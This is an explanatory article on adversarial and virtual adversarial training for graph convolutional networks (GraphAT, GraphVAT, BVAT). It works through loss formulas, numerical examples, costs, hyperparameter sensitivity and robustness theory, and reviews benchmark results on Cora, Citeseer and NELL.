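$$\mathcal L_{GraphAT}=\mathcal L_0+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}d\big(f(x_i+r_i^g,\,G\,|\,\Theta),\;f(x_j,\,G\,|\,\Theta)\big)$$

$\mathcal L_0$ is the model's ordinary loss. For a GCN, this is the cross-entropy on the $M$ labelled nodes plus a small penalty on the size of the weights. The double sum is the graph adversarial regulariser, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The regulariser needs no labels, so it covers all $N$ nodes, including the test nodes. On Cora, the cross-entropy uses 140 papers and the regulariser uses all 2,708.

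The perturbation $r_i^g$ stays constant while the weights $\Theta$ change. Both predictions in each pair depend on $\Theta$, so training can reduce the gap between them by changing the perturbed node's prediction, the neighbour's prediction, or both.

### One training step

A GCN processes the whole graph at once, so each epoch (a pass through the training data) is a single weight update:

1. The GCN predicts a class for every node from the unperturbed features $X$.
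2. GraphAT samples a few neighbours for each node and adds up the divergences between the node's prediction and theirs.
3. A backward pass gives the gradient of these divergences with respect to the features. GraphAT rescales each node's row of the gradient to length $\epsilon$, which gives a matrix of perturbations $R$.
4. The GCN predicts again, this time from $X+R$.
5. GraphAT computes the cross-entropy from the clean predictions for the labelled nodes. It then adds $\beta$ times the divergence between each node's perturbed prediction and the clean predictions for its sampled neighbours.
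6. A second backward pass gives the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and the optimiser updates them.

The next step starts from the original features and computes new perturbations for the updated weights. Feng and colleagues use Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.01. They stop training when the loss on the validation nodes has not fallen for 10 epochs in a row.

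In the earlier two-node example, with weights $(2,-1)$, the perturbation raised the divergence from 0.219 to 0.306. The gradient of this perturbed divergence with respect to the weights is $(0.139,\,-0.230)$, so a gradient descent step of size 1 on the regulariser term for node $i$ alone changes the weights to about $(1.86,\,-0.77)$. The clean probabilities move from 0.622 and 0.881 to 0.633 and 0.865, and their divergence falls from 0.219 to 0.170. The weight vector also shortens from 2.24 to 2.01, so a perturbation of the same length can no longer move the score as far.

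Feng and colleagues switch off dropout when they train with GraphAT, "for stable training". Dropout sets a random part of the network's values to zero in each forward pass to reduce overfitting. With dropout on, the clean and perturbed passes would zero different values, so their predictions would differ even without a perturbation, which probably explains the instability. Because a standard GCN uses dropout, it differs from GraphAT in both dropout and adversarial training, and a comparison between them doesn't separate the two effects.

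### What the perturbation adds to a static penalty

For a small budget, one can split the regulariser into a part that doesn't depend on the perturbation and a part that does. Let $D_i(x_i)$ again be the summed divergence between node $i$ and its neighbours, with gradient $g_i$ with respect to the node's features. By the linear approximation used to build the perturbation, it raises $D_i$ by about $\epsilon\lVert g_i\rVert$. Summing over all nodes gives

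$$\beta\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i(x_i+r_i^g)\;\approx\;\beta\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i(x_i)\;+\;\beta\,\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\nabla_{x_i}D_i(x_i)\rVert$$

The sum of the clean divergences penalises disagreement between neighbours, much like the graph Laplacian penalty but with KL divergence in place of squared difference. The perturbation adds the sum of gradient norms, which is large when a small change to a node's features would sharply widen the gap between its prediction and its neighbours' predictions.

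This approximation is less accurate in a GCN than in the two-node example, because the expansion leaves out the effect of surrounding nodes' perturbations on a node's prediction.

A static penalty is the same for a steep model and a flat one if both make the same predictions. Suppose a second model has weights $(4,1)$ and subtracts 2 from every score. It gives the two nodes the same scores as the original model, 0.5 and 2, so the Laplacian penalty is the same. But its weight vector has length 4.12 instead of 2.24, so the same perturbation budget moves its predictions further. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the perturbed divergence for node $i$ is 0.391 under the steeper model and 0.306 under the original, so GraphAT penalises the steeper model more.

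This extra penalty disappears where neighbours already agree, because the gradient is then zero however steep the model is. GraphAT therefore discourages steepness mainly around nodes whose predictions differ from their neighbours'.

Feng and colleagues expect more from GraphAT than from a static penalty because the perturbations adapt to the current weights and the perturbed nodes act as additional training data. Their results don't show how much either contributes. They found that GraphAT performed well with budgets from 0.0001 to 0.01. For given weights, the gradient term is a hundred times smaller at the lowest budget than at the highest, while the clean divergence is the same. If accuracy barely depends on the size of the gradient term, the static part may account for much of the improvement. Their ablation doesn't include a run with $\epsilon=0$, which could test this by leaving only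 the static KL penalty.

Without the supervised loss, a model could minimise the regulariser by giving every node the same class probabilities whatever its features. All the divergences would be zero and no perturbation could increase them, but the model would have learned nothing about topics. The same constant predictions also minimise the Laplacian penalty.

The cross-entropy rules this solution out. A model that gives each of Cora's seven topics a probability of 1/7 has a cross-entropy of $\log 7\approx1.95$ per labelled paper, compared with 0.11 for a model that gives the correct topic a probability of 0.9. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to smoother predictions relative to fitting the labels. Feng and colleagues found that accuracy fell when $\beta$ was too large and attributed this to underfitting.

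### GraphVAT

GraphVAT adds a VAT penalty to the GraphAT loss:

$$\mathcal L_{GraphVAT}=\mathcal L_{GraphAT}+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{N}d\big(f(x_i+r_i^v,\,G\,|\,\Theta),\;\tilde y_i\big)$$

GraphVAT makes two perturbed copies of each node, applying one perturbation to each copy rather than adding the two together. The graph adversarial perturbation $r_i^g$ moves one copy's prediction away from the neighbours' predictions. The virtual adversarial perturbation $r_i^v$, which has its own budget $\epsilon'$, moves the other copy's prediction away from the target $\tilde y_i$.

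For unlabelled nodes, $\tilde y_i$ is the model's current prediction, held fixed, so this penalty pulls the perturbed prediction back towards the clean one. For labelled nodes it is the true label, which makes the penalty an ordinary label-based adversarial loss. (With a KL divergence, an implementation has to put the label first, which gives the cross-entropy. The order in the formula would give an infinite value unless the model assigned the label a probability of exactly 1.)

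The VAT penalty compensates for GraphAT's weakness where neighbours agree, because for an unlabelled node it depends on how sharply the node's own prediction changes with its features, not on its neighbours' predictions.

In the settings that Feng, He and colleagues published with their code, GraphVAT uses $\epsilon=0.01$ for the graph adversarial perturbation and $\epsilon'=1.0$ for the virtual one on both citation graphs. If each row of features sums to one, a paper with 20 vocabulary words has a feature vector of length 0.22. The graph adversarial perturbation is then about 4% of that length, and the virtual one is more than four times that length.

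This is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' view that perturbations must be small so that the perturbed nodes resemble real data. When they use VAT without GraphAT, they set $\epsilon'$ to only 0.01 on Cora and 0.05 on Citeseer. In GraphVAT, the VAT penalty seems to act more as strong general regularisation than as protection against small changes.

### The cost of the extra passes

An ordinary GCN update takes one forward and one backward pass. Feng and colleagues count one extra pass of each kind beyond this for GraphAT, a backward pass to find the perturbations and a forward pass to compute the perturbed predictions, and two extra of each for GraphVAT. The actual count for GraphVAT is slightly higher, because VAT also needs a forward pass on the randomly nudged features before computing its gradient.

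In the first version of their paper, Feng and colleagues also measured the average time per epoch over 50 epochs on a server with two Intel Xeon processors. They left these timings out of the published version, where they call the overhead acceptable based on the number of passes.

| Training method | Extra passes per step | Citeseer (seconds) | Cora (seconds) | NELL (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
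| GCN | – | 0.042 | 0.024 | 1.170 |
| GraphAT | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.489 (11.7×) | 0.126 (5.2×) | 4.620 (3.9×) |
| GraphVAT | 2 forward, 2 backward | 0.800 (19.1×) | 0.216 (8.9×) | 5.725 (4.9×) |

The slowdown is much larger than expected from the number of passes. One likely cause is that the perturbed features are dense. A plain GCN can skip the zeros when it multiplies a sparse matrix of word counts by its first layer of weights, but $X+R$ has hardly any zeros. This can't fully explain the slowdown, since NELL has the largest feature matrix and the smallest slowdown.

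GraphAT adds little training time on these graphs in absolute terms. Accuracy on Citeseer and Cora levelled off after about 100 epochs with or without GraphAT, so training on Cora takes roughly 13 seconds instead of 2.4. Memory is a bigger obstacle than time on larger graphs. A dense feature matrix for NELL has 356 million entries and takes 1.4 gigabytes at four bytes each, and GraphAT needs a perturbation matrix of the same size. Kong and colleagues later criticised GraphAT's memory use.

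### Which neighbours to sample

The number of neighbours varies widely from node to node, so GraphAT samples up to $k$ neighbours per node and uses them to compute both the perturbation and the penalty. Feng and colleagues compared four ways to choose them. Uniform sampling gives every neighbour the same chance. Degree sampling favours neighbours with many links, and reverse-degree sampling favours those with few. PageRank sampling favours neighbours with a high PageRank score, which measures how central a node is in the graph. The table gives GraphAT's accuracy with each method.

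| Graph | Uniform | Degree | Reverse degree | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.5% | 82.9% | 82.4% | 83.1% |
| Citeseer | 73.4% | 73.0% | 73.8% | 72.6% |
| NELL | 62.3% | 61.8% | 62.1% | 62.0% |

No sampling strategy is best on all three graphs. Favouring well-connected neighbours helps slightly on Cora and hurts slightly on Citeseer, where the largest gap from uniform sampling is 0.8 points, or 8 of the 1,000 test papers. Feng and colleagues report relative changes from uniform sampling of between −0.9% and 0.1%. These figures match the sum of the changes on the three graphs, so the average change is about a third as large. Feng and colleagues chose uniform sampling because it needs no extra computation.

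Many nodes also have so few neighbours that the sampling strategy makes little difference. If $k=2$, any strategy can use all the neighbours of a paper that has only one or two.

### Sensitivity to the settings

GraphAT adds three settings: the regulariser's weight $\beta$, the budget $\epsilon$ and the number of sampled neighbours $k$. Feng and colleagues tried six values of $\beta$, five of $\epsilon$ and three of $k$, and used the validation nodes to choose among the 90 combinations. For GraphVAT, they kept the best GraphAT settings and searched another 90 combinations of $\alpha$, $\epsilon'$ and $\xi$, where $\xi$ is the size of VAT's random nudge.

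Feng and colleagues report in their paper that GraphAT performs best with $\beta$ around 0.1, where the supervised loss and the regulariser are roughly in balance, but their published commands for reproducing the results use 1.0 for Cora and 0.5 for Citeseer. The simplest explanation is that accuracy on the citation graphs hardly changes for $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1.

Another of their experiments, which fixed $\beta=1$ and $k=1$ and tuned only $\epsilon$, supports this. Accuracy was 82.5% on Cora, the same as after the full search, and 73.6% on Citeseer, compared with 73.4% after the full search. Because the full search included every combination in the smaller one, the validation nodes must have favoured a setting that did slightly worse on the test nodes. The difference is two test papers, which is probably too small to rank settings on these graphs.

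Tuning $\epsilon$ alone with $\beta=1$ did badly on NELL. In the first version of the paper, Feng and colleagues reported 45.4% with this method, compared with 62.3% after the full search and 61.2% for an ordinary GCN. The regulariser was much larger on NELL, which they thought might be due to its 210 classes. Tuning $\epsilon$ alone worked when $\beta$ was 0.01 or 0.1. They still concluded that a search over $\epsilon$ is enough, but the published version omits the NELL result and limits the claim to citation graphs. On a new graph, it is safer to check the relative size of the two losses before fixing $\beta$.

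The number of labels may also matter. The formula for the loss sums over nodes, and Cora has about 19 nodes in the regulariser for each labelled node in the cross-entropy, while NELL has up to 313. If an implementation sums these terms instead of averaging them, the same $\beta$ gives a much stronger penalty on NELL than on Cora.

Accuracy dropped sharply for budgets above 0.01. The published commands use 0.01, which was also the smallest value in the search, so the search could not show whether a smaller budget would have been better. Smaller budgets did work in the separate sensitivity test.

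GraphAT did best with one or two sampled neighbours and noticeably worse with three or five. Feng and colleagues traced the drop to early stopping, which had ended those runs after a few dozen epochs. Without early stopping, the runs reached the expected accuracy, so the drop is weak evidence against sampling more neighbours. Each extra neighbour adds a divergence to compute but no forward pass, because the clean pass already gives a prediction for every node.

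### Neural Structured Learning

Google's Neural Structured Learning (NSL), a library for the TensorFlow machine learning framework, offers a penalty computed from real neighbours and another computed from adversarial ones. *Introducing Neural Structured Learning in TensorFlow* (Juan and Ravi, 2019) presented them as alternatives, the first for data that come with a graph and the second for data that don't.

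According to TensorFlow's *The Neural Structured Learning Framework*, the graph penalty is typically the distance between the model's representations of an input and a neighbour. The adversarial penalty compares the prediction for a perturbed input with the input's true label. The framework calls the perturbed input an "adversarial neighbour", but only because its features are close to the original ones.

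TensorFlow's *Graph regularization for document classification using natural graphs* applies the graph penalty to Cora, using a fully connected network whose only input is each paper's words. With one neighbour per paper and a penalty weight of 0.1, accuracy on the 553 test papers rose from 77.6% to 79.9%, a gain of 13 correct answers. Each model was run only once. The penalty also appears to have reduced overfitting, since final-epoch training accuracy was 93.2% with it and 98.7% without it.

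These figures are not comparable with GraphAT's, because the network trained on 2,155 labelled papers instead of 140. The network also doesn't use citations after training, while a GCN uses them for every prediction.

NSL needs labels to generate adversarial neighbours because it moves the features along the gradient of a loss calculated from true labels, according to TensorFlow's *nsl.lib.gen_adv_neighbor*. The function changes only dense floating-point features and by default skips all others without warning. The Cora tutorial stores words as integers, so the function would leave them unchanged unless the user converted them to floating-point values first. NSL also has a VAT penalty that doesn't need labels and compares an input with a perturbed copy, according to TensorFlow's *nsl.lib.virtual_adv_regularizer*.

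None of these functions combines the graph and the perturbation as GraphAT does. TensorFlow's *Primary symbols*, the library's index of functions, lists separate wrappers for graph and adversarial regularisation but no combined one. A programmer could add both penalties to one loss in a custom training loop, and TensorFlow's *nsl.keras.adversarial_loss* includes an example of such a loop. This would still differ from GraphAT, because the perturbation would increase the error on the label and the graph penalty would compare only unperturbed inputs. To reproduce GraphAT, the programmer would have to compute the perturbation from the divergence between neighbours. The function that generates adversarial neighbours could probably do this if given that divergence in place of the labelled loss, though this isn't its documented purpose.

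NSL is still available but seems dormant. In 2025, Safety's *Neural-structured-learning* still listed version 1.4.0 as the latest, and the most recent event in that version's release notes is a 2021 workshop. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Neural Structured Learning in TensorFlow*, the code repository last changed on 29 January 2025, and Ecosyste.ms' *neural-structured-learning* showed no newer change about five months later. The documentation is still online, and TensorFlow's *nsl.lib.adv_regularizer* is marked as updated on 6 November 2026, but that isn't evidence of work on the library itself.

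Feng and colleagues' own code is the more direct starting point for running GraphAT, but it too is dated, since they wrote it for Python 3.6 and TensorFlow 1.8.

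## What changes when the inputs are not independent

An attacker who perturbs 1,000 photographs has 1,000 separate problems to solve, so the highest total loss is the sum of the highest individual losses:

$$\max_{r_1,\dots,r_N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(x_i+r_i)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{r_i}L_i(x_i+r_i)$$

In a GNN, the loss for node $i$ depends on the features of every node in its receptive field. If $R$ is the matrix of all perturbations, with one row per node, the equality becomes an inequality:

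$$\max_{R}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(X+R)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{R}L_i(X+R)$$

The right-hand side allows a different perturbed graph for every node. But an attacker must choose one perturbed graph for all the nodes, and a change that damages one node's prediction may protect its neighbour's.

### A path of three nodes

The earlier two-node example had scores of 0.5 and 2 from a model with weights $(2,-1)$. Suppose a third node with a score of 3.5 has a link to the second node but not to the first, so that the three form a path. Suppose also that the model now averages each node's raw score with those of its neighbours before applying the sigmoid. The averages are

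$$\frac{0.5+2}{2}=1.25,\qquad \frac{0.5+2+3.5}{3}=2,\qquad \frac{2+3.5}{2}=2.75$$

A perturbation of length 0.1 along the weight vector changes a raw score by $0.1\times\sqrt5=0.224$. Lowering node 1's raw score by that amount lowers node 1's average by 0.112 (half as much) and node 2's average by 0.075 (a third as much), even though node 2's features are unchanged.

The gap between nodes 1 and 2 was 0.75 before the perturbation. If node 2 stays at its clean average of 2, the gap widens by 0.112. If the model recomputes node 2 from the perturbed features, the gap widens by only 0.037, because node 2 moves in the same direction as node 1. The KL divergence from node 1 to node 2 rises from 0.042 to 0.058 in the first case and to 0.049 in the second. Averaging makes it harder to separate a node from its neighbours by changing that node alone.

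A second round of averaging carries the change to node 3, two edges away. The three scores then fall by 0.093, 0.062 and 0.037. Each fall is 0.224 times the probability that a two-step random walk from that node ends at node 1, where each step stays put or moves to a neighbour with equal chances. From node 3 this probability is 1/6, which gives 0.037. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) states the general result that, in a GNN with $k$ layers, the influence of other nodes on a given node follows, on average, a $k$-step random walk from that node, assuming that every path through the network is active with the same probability. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) uses a related quantity, the sum of normalised walks from each node, to bound how far an attack on the features can move a GCN's output.

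### Which comparison GraphAT makes

GraphAT compares each perturbed node with its neighbours' clean predictions, so the gap in the example widens by 0.112. No single graph produces this pair of predictions, because changing node 1's features would also change node 2's prediction. The clean prediction is still a sensible training target, but the measured divergence overstates how much disagreement the perturbation would cause in an actual graph.

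GraphAT's formulas, taken literally, perturb one node at a time, because Feng and colleagues define $G$ to include the original feature matrix. In practice, GraphAT perturbs all nodes together, with one backward pass and one forward pass.

The single backward pass matters as much as the single forward pass because it gives the gradient of one number, the total divergence over all nodes. The gradient's row for node $i$ therefore includes the effect of that node's features on its own divergence and on that of every other node whose receptive field contains it. The formula for $r_i^g$ includes only the effect on node $i$'s own divergence.

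For example, node 2's own divergence in the path has zero gradient because its neighbours lie at equal distances on either side of it. But lowering its raw score also lowers the averages of nodes 1 and 3, which moves node 1 away from node 2's clean prediction and node 3 towards it. The effect on node 1 is larger because its prediction is less certain. The total divergence therefore rises, so the backward pass gives node 2 a full-length downward perturbation. The table compares perturbing each node on its own, as in the formulas, with perturbing all three from one backward pass. The divergences are from each node's perturbed prediction to its neighbours' clean ones.

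| Node | Average score, clean | Perturbed alone | Perturbed together | Divergence, clean | Perturbed alone | Perturbed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 1.03 | 0.042 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 2.86 | 2.75 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.020 |

Node 1 moves twice as far as its own perturbation would take it. Node 3 doesn't move at all, because node 2's perturbation cancels its own. The total divergence is still higher than with separate perturbations, about 0.16 instead of 0.14. When every node has its own budget, rescaling each row of the gradient to length $\epsilon$ is the best small step for raising the total. So in a GCN, GraphAT computes a good attack on the graph's overall smoothness rather than the worst perturbation for each node.

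Feng and colleagues argue that GNNs could be more sensitive to perturbations than ordinary networks. In their four-node example, perturbing three nodes changes the prediction for the fourth. The path example suggests that sensitivity depends on whether the perturbations are coordinated. Averaging halved the effect of node 1's perturbation on its own score, so an isolated change does less damage than it would without the graph. But if all three raw scores fell by 0.224, every average would fall by the same amount. A GCN can amplify a coordinated change, because the weights it uses to combine a node with its neighbours need not sum to one. For a node with nine neighbours that have no other links, they sum to 2.1.

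### Budgets and worst cases on a shared graph

For images, $\epsilon$ limits the whole perturbation that can affect a prediction, whereas for graphs it limits only the perturbation to each node's features. If a prediction depends on 25 nodes and each has a budget of 0.01, the total perturbation can have length 0.05, because the squared lengths add up. The same $\epsilon$ therefore allows a much larger attack on a well-connected paper in a citation graph than on one with two citations.

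Attackers may also control only some of the nodes, and must then choose which ones. In the one-layer path, a change of 0.224 to node 1's raw score moves the three averages by 0.186 in total, while the same change to node 2 moves them by 0.298. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, connect this choice to the known social-network problem of finding a small group of people whose combined influence reaches the most others. Their attacks perturb the features of a few nodes without access to the model's weights or predictions, and they substantially reduced the accuracy of three popular GNNs. GraphAT instead trains against an attacker who can alter every node slightly and compute gradients through the model.

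Work on certificates, which are proofs that no allowed change can alter a prediction, shows more clearly how much the shared graph constrains an attacker. Certifying a whole graph by certifying each node separately and counting the successes lets the attacker use a different graph against each node, as Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Collective Robustness Certificates*. Their method takes the smallest number of changes that might alter each node's prediction, according to its separate certificate, and calculates how many nodes one attacker could affect by distributing a single budget over the graph. It counts a node as lost only if enough changes fall inside its receptive field.

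Suppose ten nodes have receptive fields that don't overlap, each prediction might change once three features in its field are altered, and the attacker may alter six features in total. Separate certificates guarantee none of the ten predictions, because the attacker could make all six changes in any one node's field. But six changes can threaten at most two predictions at once, so at least eight are safe.

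On Citeseer, Schuchardt and colleagues raised the average certified budget for a GCN from 7.18 deleted word entries to 351.73 by certifying predictions together rather than separately. With another type of separate certificate as the starting point, the budget for added words rose from 17.12 to 971.36. The classifiers did not change, so the increases reflect how pessimistic the separate analysis was, not a gain in robustness. They also depend on each prediction having a limited receptive field. The advantage disappears if the attacker may add edges, because any node can then become a neighbour of any other.

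These certificates count whole words, so their numbers don't apply to GraphAT, which makes small continuous changes. But by the same reasoning, a penalty that sums a separate worst case for every node trains the model against an attack that nobody could carry out on one graph.

### Virtual adversarial training on a GCN

The same difficulty arises for VAT. Sun and colleagues call the spread of a perturbation from one node to its neighbours the "propagation effect". It occurs with both their sparse perturbations, described earlier, and a dense version that can change any entry of a node's feature vector.

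The gains from VAT shrank as the number of labels increased, as one would expect if VAT mainly makes up for missing labels. Miyato and colleagues found the same pattern on handwritten digits. Results at 20 labels per class therefore probably overstate what VAT would add on a well-labelled graph.

*Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Deng, Dong and Zhu, workshop paper 2019, journal version 2023) describes a flaw in applying VAT to all nodes at once. The paper defines a node's perturbation as a change to the features of its whole receptive field, with a total length of at most $\epsilon$. When training computes these perturbations together, every node whose receptive field overlaps with node $u$'s adds its own changes to the features they share. The accumulated perturbation around $u$ can be longer than $\epsilon$, and it no longer points in the direction that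 most changes $u$'s prediction.

Two overlapping perturbations of length $\epsilon$ can add up to any length from zero, if they cancel, to $2\epsilon$, if they coincide. Both extremes occurred in the three-node path, where node 1's score moved twice as far as intended and node 3's didn't move at all. Adding a node to the batch can therefore change the perturbation of any node nearby, which doesn't happen when an image is added to a batch of images.

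The objection applies only partly to GraphAT. GraphAT rescales each node's row separately, so no node's features move by more than $\epsilon$, however many divergences contribute to the gradient. But it no longer guarantees that each node's perturbation is the worst one for that node.

### Keeping perturbations apart or optimising them together

Deng and colleagues propose two remedies, under the name batch virtual adversarial training (BVAT).

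The sample-based version, S-BVAT, applies the penalty to only 100 nodes in each training step, chosen so that their receptive fields do not overlap. In a GCN with $K$ layers, a node's receptive field includes every node within $K$ edges of it, so two fields are disjoint only if their centres are more than $2K$ edges apart. With two layers, the centres must be at least five edges apart, because at four edges the node halfway between them would belong to both fields.

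Deng and colleagues state the condition as at least $2K$ nodes on the shortest path, which is correct if you count only the nodes between the two centres. Their algorithm picks a node at random, rules out all nodes within $2K$ edges of it, and repeats until it has picked 100 nodes. It then computes each perturbation with one step of power iteration, as in ordinary VAT, and scales it to length $\epsilon$ over the whole receptive field.

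This restores both properties that the overlap destroyed. However, each step uses fewer than 4% of Cora's nodes, though the selection changes from step to step. The approach also depends on the graph being sparse. If every pair of nodes were within four edges of each other, only one node could be chosen per step. Nodes in dense parts of the graph are less likely to be selected, because many other choices rule them out.

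The optimisation-based version, O-BVAT, accepts the overlap and searches for one perturbation matrix for the whole graph:

$$\max_R\;\frac1N\sum_{u=1}^{N}D_{KL}\big(p(y|X_u,\hat\Theta)\,\big\|\,p(y|X_u+R_u,\hat\Theta)\big)-\gamma\lVert R\rVert_F^2$$

Here $X_u$ contains the features in node $u$'s receptive field and $R_u$ the corresponding rows of $R$. The last term is $\gamma$ times the sum of the squared entries of $R$, which penalises large perturbations but sets no fixed limit on their size. O-BVAT starts from random noise and takes ten steps with the Adam optimiser. It looks for a perturbation that is bad for the nodes on average, not the worst case for each node. This is the left-hand side of the inequality at the start of this section, with a penalty in place of the budget.

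Deng and colleagues compared the attacks by training an ordinary GCN on Cora and measuring how much each method's perturbations changed its predictions. Both versions of BVAT changed the predictions more than VAT did. One step of power iteration made VAT and S-BVAT much stronger than random noise and further steps added little, while O-BVAT kept improving for about ten steps. These results support the claim that overlap weakens VAT. The evidence is less clear for O-BVAT because it has no fixed budget, so some of its lead may come from larger perturbations.

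As intended, S-BVAT's perturbations also changed the predictions of a model trained with S-BVAT less than they changed an ordinary GCN's. The same was true of O-BVAT. Each model was tested on the kind of attack it had trained on, so these results provide little evidence about other attacks.

The table gives test accuracy in percent. The figures with a ± are averages over ten runs.

| Training method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | NELL |
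|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 | 66.0 |
| Random perturbations | 82.3 ± 2.0 | 71.4 ± 1.9 | 79.2 ± 0.6 | 65.9 ± 1.0 |
| VAT | 82.8 ± 0.8 | 73.0 ± 0.7 | 79.5 ± 0.3 | 66.0 ± 1.1 |
| S-BVAT | 83.4 ± 0.6 | 73.1 ± 1.3 | 79.6 ± 0.5 | 66.0 ± 0.9 |
| O-BVAT | 83.6 ± 0.5 | 74.0 ± 0.6 | 79.9 ± 0.4 | 67.1 ± 0.6 |

S-BVAT tests the objection most directly, because it differs from VAT mainly in removing the overlap. Its accuracy is 0.6 points higher than VAT's on Cora, 0.1 higher on Citeseer and Pubmed, and the same on NELL. So overlap may be a real defect in the perturbations but not reduce accuracy much. However, S-BVAT also penalises far fewer nodes per step, which could hide some of the benefit of removing the overlap.

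O-BVAT scores 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than VAT on all four graphs. If the ± figures are standard deviations, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But O-BVAT also runs ten optimisation steps where VAT runs one, so its advantage could come as much from a more thorough search as from treating the nodes jointly. On NELL, VAT and S-BVAT only match the plain GCN, although Deng and colleagues write that all their methods beat both the plain GCN and random perturbations by a large margin on all four graphs.

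Part of the improvement over the plain GCN may also come from an entropy term in the loss for VAT and BVAT. This term rewards confident predictions and is commonly added when labels are scarce. Deng and colleagues varied its weight on Cora and found that validation accuracy stayed high over a wide range, so they credited the perturbations with most of the gain.

Neither version takes long to run on a small graph. On a graphics card, an epoch on Cora took 0.036 seconds with an ordinary GCN, 0.039 with S-BVAT and 0.106 with O-BVAT. Memory was a problem on NELL, for which Deng and colleagues used 61,278 features per node. A dense perturbation matrix would have had about four billion entries and needed 16 gigabytes, more than their card had, so they perturbed only a sparse set of entries.

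### Theory for dependent nodes

Standard results on generalisation assume that training examples are drawn independently from some distribution. In adversarial training on a graph, nodes influence each other's predictions, so perturbing one node can change the predictions for others.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, derived a bound for this setting. They used uniform stability, which measures how much a trained model's loss can change when one training example is replaced. For a GCN with $K$ layers, trained on $n$ labelled nodes for $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the expected gap between training and test loss under attack is at most of the order of

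$$(\eta K C_G)^{T}\left(\alpha_x\epsilon+\frac{K C_G}{n}\right)$$

The constant $\alpha_x$ measures how quickly the loss gradient changes with the features. $C_G$ depends on the sizes of the features, the weights and the graph filter, which is the matrix that mixes neighbouring nodes in each layer. The filter's norm appears in $C_G$ to the fourth power with two layers and to the eighth with three. These powers account for perturbations spreading from node to node.

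More labelled nodes shrink the second term in the brackets but not the first, so the budget contributes to the bound however large the training set is. The bound indicates which design choices matter, but it is useless as a number because the factor in front is too large. If $\eta KC_G$ were only 1.1, the factor would be about 190 million after 200 steps.

Experiments on six graphs partly confirmed those indications. The gap between training and test accuracy under attack was largest with an unnormalised filter, which adds up neighbours' features instead of averaging them. The gap generally grew with the number of layers, and regularising the weights reduced it. During training it rose and then levelled off, whereas the bound keeps growing exponentially.

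The analysis by Cao and colleagues still partly assumes independence. They treat the labelled nodes as samples from an unknown distribution, and their training algorithm defines each node's perturbation as the one that maximises that node's own loss. They also study a label-based loss on the training nodes, whereas GraphAT's regulariser covers every node.

One way around the dependence between nodes is to treat each whole graph as one example. Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026) do this in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, which studies graph classification, where each independent sample is a complete graph with one label, such as a molecule. The attacker can move every node's features by up to $\epsilon$ and alter the edges, all to increase a single loss. Nodes then interact only within an example, as pixels do within a photograph.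 Their bound improves on earlier ones because the number of classes replaces a factor that depends on the network's width. The bound can't be used for Cora, which is a single graph, because the general inequality behind it divides by the number of training graphs minus one, which would be zero.

For predictions within one graph, *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a more suitable approach. The graph is treated as fixed, and the question is how well a model that has seen the labels of some nodes will predict the rest. The approach uses transductive Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a class of models can match random labels on a random subset of the nodes. For a GCN, the bound depends on the graph filter and on its product with the features. The bound fits the transductive setting in which Feng and colleagues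 tested GraphAT, but it applies only to clean inputs. Extending it to GraphAT would require a bound on the effect of one perturbation matrix shared by labelled and unlabelled nodes.

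## Measured gains in accuracy and stability

In 2019, Feng and colleagues tested GraphAT on two citation graphs, Citeseer and Cora, and on the knowledge graph NELL. They trained a GCN in four ways and listed GraphSGAN, another model, for comparison. The table gives percentage accuracy on the test nodes.

| Method | Citeseer | Cora | NELL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary training | 69.3 | 81.4 | 61.2 |
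| GCN with VAT | 72.4 | 79.3 | 63.3 |
| GraphAT | 73.4 | 82.5 | 62.3 |
| GraphVAT | 73.7 | 82.6 | 64.7 |
| GraphSGAN | 73.1 | 83.0 | – |

GraphAT improved accuracy over ordinary training by 4.1 percentage points on Citeseer and 1.1 points on both Cora and NELL. Each citation graph has 1,000 test papers, so GraphAT classified 41 more papers correctly on Citeseer and 11 more on Cora. Adding the VAT penalty raised those counts by only three on Citeseer and one on Cora, but it added 2.4 points on NELL, more than GraphAT had gained there without it.

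Feng and colleagues report one number per method, with no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to know how much of the smaller gains is due to luck. On Cora, GraphAT classified 11 more test papers correctly than the ordinary GCN. Suppose GraphAT alone was right on 36 papers and the GCN alone on 25. If each model were equally likely to be the one that was right on each of those 61 papers, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in five. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the gap of 41 papers on Citeseer. Even if exactly one model had been right on 201 papers, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. These calculations cover only luck in the choice of test papers, and the random starting weights add further variation.

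Ding, Tang and Zhang's *Semi-supervised Learning on Graphs with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) introduced GraphSGAN, a generative adversarial network. One network generates fake nodes, and another learns to classify the real nodes and recognise the fakes. The paper's accuracies for GraphSGAN match those in the table and are averages over ten random choices of labelled and test papers, with a spread of 1.3 points on Cora and 1.8 on Citeseer. It lists a plain GCN at 80.1% on Cora and 67.9% on Citeseer, so GraphSGAN led by 2.9 and 5.2 points. GraphVAT led Feng and colleagues' own GCN by less, 1.2 and 4.4 points. Feng and colleagues call the two methods comparable in accuracy but prefer GraphVAT because it needs no second network and works with an existing model.

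### Where the figure of 4.51% comes from

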